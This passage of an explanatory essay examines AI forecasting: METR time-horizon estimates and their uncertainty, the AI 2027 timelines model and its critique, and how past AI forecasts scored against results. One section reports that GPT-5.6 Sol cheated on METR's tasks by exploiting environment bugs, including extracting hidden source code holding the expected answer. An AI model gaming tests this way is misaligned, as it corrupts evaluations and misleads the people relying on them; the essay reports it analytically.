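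The interval doesn't account for errors in the human time for each task, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In a study of its modelling choices, METR (2026) found that 80% of individual human attempts came within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of 4. The interval also doesn't account for the possibility that the S-shaped curve is the wrong one. The same study shows how much Claude Opus 4.6's horizon depends on such choices.

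| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h |
| Rough correction for errors in task length | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks and the length correction together | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, giving the model extra successes surprisingly lowers its horizon. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a few failures on very easy tasks force it to fall slowly and cross 50% at a longer task length. METR thinks that reasonable analysis choices mostly give horizons inside the published intervals, which are wide, and that the selection of tasks matters more.

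ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for random uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%. A systematic error would matter far more. If METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, about as much as METR's length correction lowers the horizon for Opus 4.6. These corrections don't settle whether the published horizons are too long or too short.

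### Readings at the edge of the test

On 8 May 2026 METR published a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The upper end of the interval is nearly twice the length of the longest task, so it is an extrapolation that depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

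METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends on how METR counts those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
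| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The interval in the first row doesn't include the estimate in the second, because each interval is calculated as if its own scoring rule were correct. The upper end of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, so almost nothing limits the curve at that end.

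METR has since added longer tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that require judgement. METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations that AI systems designed for them useful. (The article also says the original chart showed horizons doubling every four months. The original figure was seven.)

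Changing the task suite can also change a model's estimated time horizon. When METR enlarged its suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. Someone who compares estimates from the two suites could mistake that 55% increase for progress.

### From a horizon to a date

If horizons keep doubling at a steady pace, the time until they reach a target is the number of doublings needed, log₂(target/present), multiplied by the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues chose a target of 167 hours, about a month of work, partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. Going from 16 to 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings.

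In METR's January figures, the doubling time is 196.5 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. This table gives the number of days until the horizon reaches 167 hours, starting from the Mythos Preview estimate and from each end of its interval.

| Present horizon | Doublings needed | At 89 days | At 131 days | At 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
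| 55 hours | 1.6 | 143 | 210 | 315 |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 301 | 443 | 665 |
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 382 | 563 | 844 |

The middle row corresponds to March 2027, July 2027 and March 2028, counting from May 2026. For GPT-5.6 Sol at 131 days per doubling, the wait is 509 days if cheating counts as failure and 162 days if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating. If cheating counts as success, the model has already passed the target.

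### Why none of these is a forecast interval

The range from 301 to 665 days has no probability attached, so it can't be read as an interval forecast for the date. The three doubling times are fits to overlapping stretches of the same data. There is no reason to treat the fastest as a 10th percentile or the slowest as a 90th, and the true rate could easily fall outside the range.

The range from 210 to 563 days comes from a 95% interval for one model's measured horizon, and the calculation treats 131 days as exact, so the range is not a 95% interval for future progress. The corners of the table don't have percentages either. Kwa and colleagues point out that errors in the horizons are highly correlated between models, since a task suite that happens to be easy for AI raises all of them together. They are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon, and pairing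 the lowest horizon with the slowest rate doesn't produce a 97.5th percentile.

METR's original paper gives an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030 for when the horizon reaches 167 hours. Kwa and colleagues calculated it by perturbing their data 10,000 times, for example by resampling tasks and models, and extending the trend each time. They note that it leaves out most of their uncertainty, which comes from possible changes in the trend and from whether the tasks resemble real work. Even the slowest rate in the table above now gives March 2028, before the interval begins.

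The trend may have changed since METR fitted these rates. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Those scores come from a different index, but if time horizons began growing faster by the same factor, their doubling time would fall from 131 days to 69, and the time they take to grow from 16 to 167 hours would fall from 443 days to 233.

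Doubling the length of a task may not add the same amount of difficulty at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. About half of the doublings between GPT-4, whose horizon was 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5 fall in that easier range. A doubling time fitted to data that include this range may therefore be too short for longer tasks, although the recent acceleration in horizon growth is evidence against this.

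A forecast also depends on whose working speed defines the target. METR measures tasks by the time a skilled outsider new to the project would need. Kwa and colleagues found that people who maintained a piece of software fixed problems in it 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors did. AI that can do a month of an insider's work is therefore 2.3 to 4.2 doublings beyond AI that can do a month of an outsider's, or 304 to 546 days at 131 days per doubling. That could more than double the wait, and no confidence interval accounts for the extra time. Naam adds that in OpenAI's records of its own AI use, horizons at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the chart would predict.

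To produce a forecast interval, a forecaster has to assign probabilities to whatever the measurement leaves uncertain. Suppose a forecaster gives the doubling time a lognormal distribution with a median of 131 days and a log-spread of 0.5, and converts Mythos Preview's interval into a normal distribution for the number of doublings. The 80% interval for the wait is then roughly 220 to 880 days. Fixing the present horizon at exactly 16 hours would narrow it only to about 230 to 840 days, so almost all the width comes from the forecaster's judgment about the doubling time rather than from METR's error bars.

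### The April 2025 simulation

The timelines model published with *AI 2027* does this on a larger scale. It forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that does the coding work of a human AI researcher 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One version extends METR's trend, using the time horizon at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. The other, preferred version starts from a benchmark of research engineering tasks and estimates the gaps between scoring very well on that benchmark and doing the real job.

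The version that extends the trend needs these inputs:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Present 80% horizon | 15 minutes, with no uncertainty |
| Present doubling time | median 4.5 months, 80% interval 2.5 to 9 |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | about 10 years (Lifland) or 1.5 months (Jurkovic) |
| Shape of the trend | about 40% for steady doubling and 40% for doublings that each take 10% less time than the last |
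| Further adjustments | a few months for the AI to become cheap, and faster research as AI helps with it |

The first two rows have some connection to METR's data. The others are mostly judgements. The clearest case is the required horizon, where the estimates of two colleagues who had read the same evidence differed by a factor of 80.

A computer then draws a random value for each uncertain input, works out the resulting date, and repeats this many times. One draw might have a constant doubling time of 6 months and a required horizon of three working years. Reaching that horizon takes 14.6 doublings, or 87 months before the adjustments. The 25th percentile is the date by which a quarter of the runs have reached the milestone. The result is a proper forecast distribution, so its percentiles can be read in the usual way. But it depends on the authors' beliefs about the inputs and on their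 formula, and more runs would only make the percentiles more precise, without testing either.

In April 2025 the medians of the two versions were 2027 and 2028. AI Futures Project reports that Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030 because he allowed for the possibility that the model was flawed or missing something.

### The critique and the corrections

In June 2025 a computational physicist who had read the code published a long critique. He objected most to the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes a fraction *a* less time than the one before, then *n* doublings take

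*T* × (1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*) / *a* months.

As *n* grows, this approaches *T*/*a*. If *T* is 4.5 months and *a* is 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Beyond that point the formula gives meaningless complex numbers. When someone reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

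The curve's shape matters a great deal even if the simulation uses it only up to the required horizon, which the curve reaches before it breaks down. These are the waits in months for each required horizon, before the adjustments for cost and faster research.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 | 29 |
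| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |

The accelerating curve halves Lifland's wait. It also reduces the effect of the large disagreement about the required horizon from 28 months to 8.

The physicist also complained that the model gave no uncertainty to the starting horizon or to the 10%. Omitting it for the 10% is more serious. A factor-of-2 error in the starting horizon shifts the steady-doubling dates by one doubling, or 4.5 months, while changing the 10% to 5% or 15% moves Lifland's 37 months to 51 or 28. A reader of the final percentiles can't tell that the authors had doubts about an input the model holds fixed.

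Lifland, answering for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed to fix several mistakes and paid the critic a $500 bounty. They dropped one argument for the accelerating curve, that AI companies were releasing models sooner after training them. The critic had shown that, if anything, this makes progress look faster than it is. Lifland also agreed that a graph they had posted online didn't represent a typical run of the model, and that they should have said that even the "exponential" case accelerates once AI speeds up research.

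He agreed that the choice of curve was "fairly arbitrary" but still defended the model as the least bad one available. He thought a forecast should include every important factor, even if there is no data on it. Without the accelerating curve, he wrote, the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would be much lower, but still above 10%. A commenter replied that a forecast by thoughtful people who found functions to match their intuitions is a different kind of evidence from extending a measured trend.

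Both sides have a point. Leaving acceleration out gives it a probability of zero, which nobody in the exchange could justify. But if one unmeasured number can halve the forecast wait, the simulation can't be much better evidence than the judgement behind that number. The simulation does let outsiders find the number and argue about it, which they couldn't do with a curve that someone had only imagined.

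Before the critique appeared, Lifland had posted a revised model with medians of 2029 and 2030 for the arrival of superhuman coders and a 25% to 40% chance that they would arrive by the end of 2027. In his reply, he first wrote that the critique would not significantly move his overall median, and later added that it plausibly would. In July he changed his median for AGI to a date two years later, citing the corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

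### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the simulation in December 2025, put the full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the simulation had. Most of that shift came from changes in the modelling rather than news about AI. The April version's intervals didn't cover this source of error, because they were calculated as if the model's structure were right. Restructuring the model moved the forecast by several years, which suggests that those intervals were too narrow, even if they accurately reflected the inputs.

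According to METR's January note on limitations, the input that now matters most is the factor by which each doubling of the time horizon gets easier or harder than the last. This factor developed from the earlier 10% figure. Changing it can move the first Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, from 2028 to 2050. There is little data on it because so few doublings have happened.

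In the comments on its model's launch post, the AI Futures Project defended the view that the growth of time horizons accelerates. It argued that if AI will one day beat people at tasks of any length, its horizon must become infinite, which can't happen through steady doubling. A physicist replied that an AI needs only a horizon longer than a human career to be superhuman, and that horizons could keep doubling past that point, just as chess programs kept improving after they had beaten every grandmaster. The project kept its view but called his position reasonable, and pointed out that the model can express it with a steady trend and a lower required horizon.

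Lifland's estimate of that required horizon has grown from 10 years for the superhuman coder to 125 years for the Automated Coder. The milestones differ slightly, but on a steady trend the increase alone adds 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months at 131 days each. So a forecaster who accepts METR's chart entirely can still push the date back by more than a year by raising the required horizon, which the chart doesn't measure.

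Lifland doesn't take the model's output as his own forecast here either. In January 2026, his median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's. His median for AI that outdoes top experts at everything was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out how AI might speed up hardware research and the wider economy.

### Median inputs and median outputs

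The website for the December model displays a date computed with every input at its median. Newspapers took this figure for Kokotajlo's view in their coverage of *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project warns that this date can differ significantly from the median of the simulated dates. With the two lognormal stages used earlier, the difference was 2 to 3 years out of about 14, but longer tails make it much larger.

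Suppose a project has two independent stages, and each takes 1, 2 or 9 years with equal probability. The median of each stage is 2 years, so a run at median inputs takes 4 years. The nine equally likely combinations give these totals:

| | Second stage: 1 year | 2 years | 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage: 1 year | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 years | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| 9 years | 10 | 11 | 18 |

The totals, in order, are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18. The median is the fifth of the nine, 10 years, which is two and a half times the 4 years that median inputs give. Each stage has only a one-in-three chance of taking 9 years, but the chance that at least one of them does is five in nine, and the run at median inputs leaves out that possibility.

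Adding averages gives the right average for the total. Each stage takes 4 years on average, and the two together average 8. Adding the medians would also give the right median if the stages always went well or badly together, because the possible totals would then be 2, 4 and 18 years, with 4 in the middle.

The shortcut also works when only one input is uncertain and a higher value always means a later date. With steady doubling and Lifland's required horizon fixed at 10 years, the wait is 16.3 times the doubling time. An 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months for the doubling time therefore gives one of 41 to 147 months for the wait, with a median of 73. The shortcut also gives the right median when two independent lognormal inputs are multiplied, because the median of the product is the product of the medians. It fails when skewed stages are added. It also fails when the uncertainty is over which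 curve to use, because no curve is the median of steady and accelerating growth in the way that 2 is the median of 1, 2 and 9.

The critic of the April model mostly used point estimates from the middle of the authors' distributions, and noted that this was only an approximation. For a forecast with several skewed steps, the date calculated from median inputs will usually be earlier than the simulation's median date. Anyone with the code can measure the gap by running the simulation a few thousand times. A reader without the code should check which of the two a published date is, since either can appear on a website or in a headline as "the model's prediction".

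## Forecasts of AI progress that have come due

Forecasters have put intervals on quantities that become known within a year or two, such as company revenue and scores on benchmarks, the standard test sets that developers use to compare AI systems. Several batches of these forecasts can now be checked against results, whereas the percentiles of an AGI simulation can't be checked until AGI arrives.

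### Scoring a hit and a miss

The hit rate counts a miss of a month the same as a miss of a century, and it ignores the width of the interval. The interval score accounts for both. For a 50% interval, it is the width plus four times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval.

| 50% interval | Width | Distance missed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 to 2034 | 6 | 3 | 6 + 4 × 3 = 18 |
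| 2027 to 2040 | 13 | 0 | 13 |

Lower scores are better, so the wide interval does better here. If the event had happened in 2031, both intervals would have contained it, and the narrow one would have scored 6 against the wide one's 13. The narrow interval scores better for every date up to about October 2035, and the wide one for every later date. One event is therefore weak evidence about which forecaster is better.

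For an interval that should miss a share α of the time, the factor of four becomes 2/α, which is 10 for an 80% interval and 20 for a 90% interval. A forecaster who claims that misses will be rare therefore receives a larger penalty for each one.

Many forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths gave intervals at several levels. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explains how to combine them into a single weighted interval score. Each interval's score gets a weight of α/2, so a 50% interval contributes a quarter of its width, and an 80% interval a tenth, plus the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The total splits into parts for width, forecasting too low and forecasting too high, which helps a grader see what went wrong. In the example, the first forecaster's 18 points are 6 for width and 12 for being too early.

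### How little a dozen results prove

Suppose only three of a forecaster's last twelve 50% intervals contained the result. If the results are independent, a calibrated forecaster would do this badly or worse 7% of the time. A forecaster whose intervals really contain a third of the results, as the Harvard students' did, would do so 39% of the time. The record shifts the odds towards overconfidence by a factor of about five. This is useful evidence, but it shouldn't persuade someone who had good reason to trust the forecaster that they are overconfident.

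But AI results are not independent. If the twelve intervals came in three groups of four that always hit or missed together, a calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer hits 12.5% of the time. With two groups of six, that would happen 25% of the time.

Epidemiologists can collect results much faster than AI forecasters, who usually get a handful a year. *EpiFlow* (2026), a framework for forecasting disease from wastewater, measures the hit rate for a single date as the share of locations where the interval contained that day's value. These results aren't fully independent, because neighbouring places have related epidemics, but new ones keep coming in.

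### The 2021 benchmark contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, where professional forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. For each of four benchmarks, they gave a probability distribution for the best score any AI system would have reached by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022) graded the first year's forecasts in *AI forecasting one year in*.

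| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from maths contests) | 12.7% | 50.3%, far in the upper tail |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) | 57.1% | 68%, far in the upper tail |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | somewhat higher, but not far in the tail |
| CIFAR-10 (pictures altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | somewhat lower, but not far in the tail |

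The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened. Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected it to pass 50% by 2025, but it did so three years earlier, with a 50.3% result published on the day the forecasts came due. The forecasters would have looked far better if the deadline had been one day earlier.

Part of the error may have come from Hypermind's interface, which limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions, so forecasters could not always express their full uncertainty. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider limit would have put the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. He blamed himself for the MATH miss, because he thought the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even with a wider limit. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score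 using a tool without this limit. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

One reader suggested that the forecasters could have checked in 2021 how quickly scores had risen on earlier benchmarks after their release. On LAMBADA, a language benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader thought the forecasters should have given even a MATH score of 80% more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was easy to say afterwards.

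In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own distributions for the June 2023 results on MATH and MMLU. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, so both were inside his 50% interval. A calibrated forecaster would get both inside a quarter of the time. Metaculus did about as well, but the Hypermind forecasters missed badly on MMLU for a second year. Steinhardt had warned them in advance that their median of 72.5% looked too low, because he estimated that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%.

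Steinhardt's comparison of his forecasts with those of AI experts in another tournament shows how much the ends of a distribution matter. Their medians for the 2024 MATH score were nearly the same, 80.7% for him and 80% for the experts, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. A year later, Metaculus gave a 7% chance that the score would pass his 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would pass theirs, when each should have been near 5%. Steinhardt thinks he did better because he had practised calibration more, and he thinks most novices underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be. This test is weaker than a comparison with the actual score, because it uses a later forecast.

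### Eighty per cent intervals for 2025

The largest graded set of AI intervals comes from a survey by the AI Digest website. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, 421 people forecast what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. They could add an 80% interval to each numerical answer, and a bit more than a third did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI trends.)

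| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
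| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans who call technology the top US problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

In total, about 702 of the 906 intervals (77%) contained the result. That is close to the 80% the forecasters were aiming for, and about twice the 39% that Soll and Klayman found when they asked people directly for an 80% range. These forecasters had advantages over people in a laboratory. They saw the current value of each quantity and had to forecast only a year ahead. They also chose whether to give an interval, so those who did may have been more practised.

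The 906 intervals are a weaker test than they seem, because they concern only seven results. If revenue had grown to $20 billion instead of $30.4 billion, many of the intervals that missed would have contained the result. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, and the 85.8% may still be based on the lower figure.

Forecasters in the survey underestimated revenue and progress on Cybench, and overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The real figure was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many people said they expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far short of the result.

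The median forecast for FrontierMath was the most accurate in the table, and almost exactly right, but only because errors in opposite directions offset each other. About a week into the survey, OpenAI announced a model called o3, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards.

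Some forecasts for RE-Bench were higher than its estimated maximum score, which could have been checked before any results came in. That maximum is 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores for the benchmark's seven tasks. Epoch AI suspects that the people who forecast more than this hadn't considered the limit.

People who expect AGI early do not always overestimate progress. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 in this survey, and two of his colleagues came 10th and 16th. They did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the crowd expected. On RE-Bench, Kokotajlo was among those who overestimated progress. AI Futures Project had also checked the scenario in *AI 2027* against events, and in April 2026 it put the real pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's. At that pace, an event the scenario placed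 23 months after publication would take about 35 months. *AI 2027* presented the scenario as faster than its authors' median forecast, so a slower pace doesn't by itself count against their forecasts.

### Intervals that cannot all be right

A grader can sometimes show that a group is overconfident before any results are in. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, each as a 90% interval. One question asked what share of the participants in a well-known programming contest the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) reports that the answers were so narrow and so scattered that at most half of these 90% intervals could contain the truth. Forecasters who had no idea could have answered "between 0% and 100%", which was certain to contain it.

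The check counts how many intervals contain each possible result. The highest count is an upper limit on the number of hits. Suppose four of ten people answer 50–80, four answer 85–99, and two answer 0–100. A result of 70 or 90 gives six hits, and no result gives more. The group's hit rate therefore can't exceed 60%, although everyone claimed 90%.

Carlini found overconfidence on every question, both among readers who expected very fast progress and among those who expected very little. The count cannot show which group was wrong. Some readers may also have had different contests in mind, which would scatter the answers even if each reader was well calibrated. When he published in February 2025, he considered it too early to grade anyone. The first questions come due in 2027.

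Some AGI forecasts that look incompatible pass the same check. The Metaculus 50% interval for general AI ends in October 2036, and the 50% interval of the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert starts in 2039. At most one of them can contain the date. But on average, only one of two calibrated 50% intervals should contain it, so the disagreement isn't evidence of overconfidence. The two forecasts also define AGI differently.

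### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who gave the middle forecast of 13 years in the 2023 discussion with Kokotajlo and Erdil, came third in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026 she reviewed her 2025 answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had forecast revenue of about $17 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. She then gave a 20th percentile, a median and an 80th percentile for several quantities at the end of 2026. The range from the 20th to the 80th percentile is a 60% interval.

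| Quantity | Value at the time | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon reported by METR | 4.8 hours | 15 hours | 24 hours | about 40 hours |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $60 billion | $110 billion | $300 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top issue | 1% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists, in percentage points | +4.4 | −10 | +4 | +8 |

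By early March, Cotra already considered her time horizon forecast much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so she didn't take the number literally. But the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, and ten months of the year remained. She wrote that she would expect a horizon of over 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

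A lognormal curve that roughly fits her January percentiles gives less than a 1% chance of a horizon of more than 100 hours. Her actual forecast probably had a fatter tail. She had described her 80th percentile as a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately, and guessed that it would "really" be 40 hours.

In January, Cotra could have found the weak point in her forecast by converting its percentiles into growth rates. Counting from the day of the forecast, reaching a horizon of 15 hours by the end of the year requires a doubling every 7.0 months, 24 hours requires one every 5.0 months, and 40 hours one every 3.8 months. Two weeks later, METR published a doubling time of 89 days, or about 2.9 months, which would bring the horizon to about 74 hours by the end of the year. Cotra knew that growth might have sped up, and had raised her median from somewhat under 20 hours to 24 because of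 it. But even her 80th percentile assumed slower growth than METR's recent figure.

Later measurements may not settle how accurate Cotra's forecast was. In May, METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview passed her 20th percentile. GPT-5.6 Sol followed in June, but its estimated horizon depends on how METR treats its cheating. The interval score for a 60% interval is the width plus five times the distance missed. If the year's record is 16 hours, her interval scores 25. If it is 71 hours, which METR gets by discarding the attempts that involved cheating, the score is 180. If it is 270 hours, which counts cheating as success, the score is 1,175. METR has also added longer tasks since then, as Cotra had expected, so the test in December will differ from the one she was forecasting about.

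In the same January post she listed ten tasks. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do each of the first five by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. In August she scored these forecasts early, with help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

| | Achieved, or probably achieved | Unclear | Not yet |
|---|---|---|---|
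| Five tasks at 80% | a Pokémon game, a simple visual novel, the hardest problem in the 2026 maths olympiad | a child's birthday party | a four-minute film |
| Five tasks at 20% | | a publishable maths paper | a complex new card game, a wedding, a festival-quality film, a long and excellent game |

She concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of completed tasks alone doesn't show this. About 60% of the forecast period had passed. If the chance of success accrues at a steady rate over the year, 62% of the tasks she gave an 80% chance should be done by then, which is 3.1 of the five. The expected number for the 20% tasks is 0.6. The actual counts, three and possibly one, are about what her own probabilities predicted. Her conclusion can still be right, because AI improves during the year and most of the successes should come late.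 She also considered details that the count leaves out, such as how close the unfinished tasks are to being done. She adds that she had chosen tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants, including superforecasters and experts on the risks it covered. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had been resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group gave to the AI results that later occurred.

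| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI gold at the maths olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these are the chances of a result at least that good, any result with a chance under 10% should fall outside an 80% interval. If each group is treated as one forecaster, the superforecasters' intervals would have missed three of the four results, and the experts' only the olympiad result.

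In these cases the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 by superforecasters and $3.50 by experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million by superforecasters and 0.60 million by experts. A general tendency to expect fast progress would explain the results for both AI and climate technology, even if the experts had no special insight into AI. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

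Two crude rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, were more accurate than the individual participants. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but it was not more accurate than extending the trend.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the institute's newer panel asked AI experts to forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

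The forecasts were too low, but the miss is less dramatic than "five years of progress in a few weeks" suggests. The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% means it solved five, with a standard error of about 12 percentage points. One reader pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one problem and together had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added two. The forecasts also concern the best score so far, which can't fall, so one lucky run on an easy batch of problems raises it permanently. They were also medians, which don't show how wide the experts' distributions were. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030.

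The same survey produced a 50% interval that can soon be checked. The median expert gave a 25% chance that leading AI companies' market value per employee in 2026 would be $13 million or less, and a 25% chance that it would be $21 million or more. In the third quarter of 2025 it was $14.2 million, near the bottom of that interval.

### Energy costs

Forecasts of energy technology have a longer record. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts made from various past years with the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. Some forecasts came from experts, who had stated probabilities for future costs. Meng and colleagues produced the others with simple models that extend a trend, assuming that cost falls either as more units come into use (Wright's law) or steadily with time (Moore's law).

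The models' distributions contained the 2019 costs more often than the experts' did, and the models' medians were closer to those costs. For 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) similarly reports that reviews of past technology forecasts often find experts seriously overconfident, with too many results outside their ranges.

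All the methods, including the models, underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. Such a change affects many technologies at once, so six forecasts that miss because of it provide little more evidence than one. The large jump in AI investment could similarly cause a dozen benchmark forecasts to miss together.

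The energy study and the institute's tournament both support extending a trend over relying on individual judgement, but the forecaster still has to choose the trend. Cotra extended METR's long-run trend and got under 20 hours, while the recent trend gives about 74 hours. An interval needs to be wide enough to allow for both trends. The hydrogen forecasts show that technologies can also improve more slowly than experts think.

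### From next year's benchmarks to AGI

A forecaster whose 80% intervals for next year's benchmark scores contain only half of the results should widen their interval for AGI too. But doing well on short-range forecasts gives only limited reassurance about long-range ones. In the production-planning game described earlier, students' intervals missed much more often when they forecast three days ahead than when they forecast one. Sarma and colleagues argue that a forecaster may be well calibrated on a precise question about a test score but poorly calibrated on a vague one about human-level intelligence. They also cite a study of 95 older predictions of AI's arrival, which found experts' forecasts indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed.

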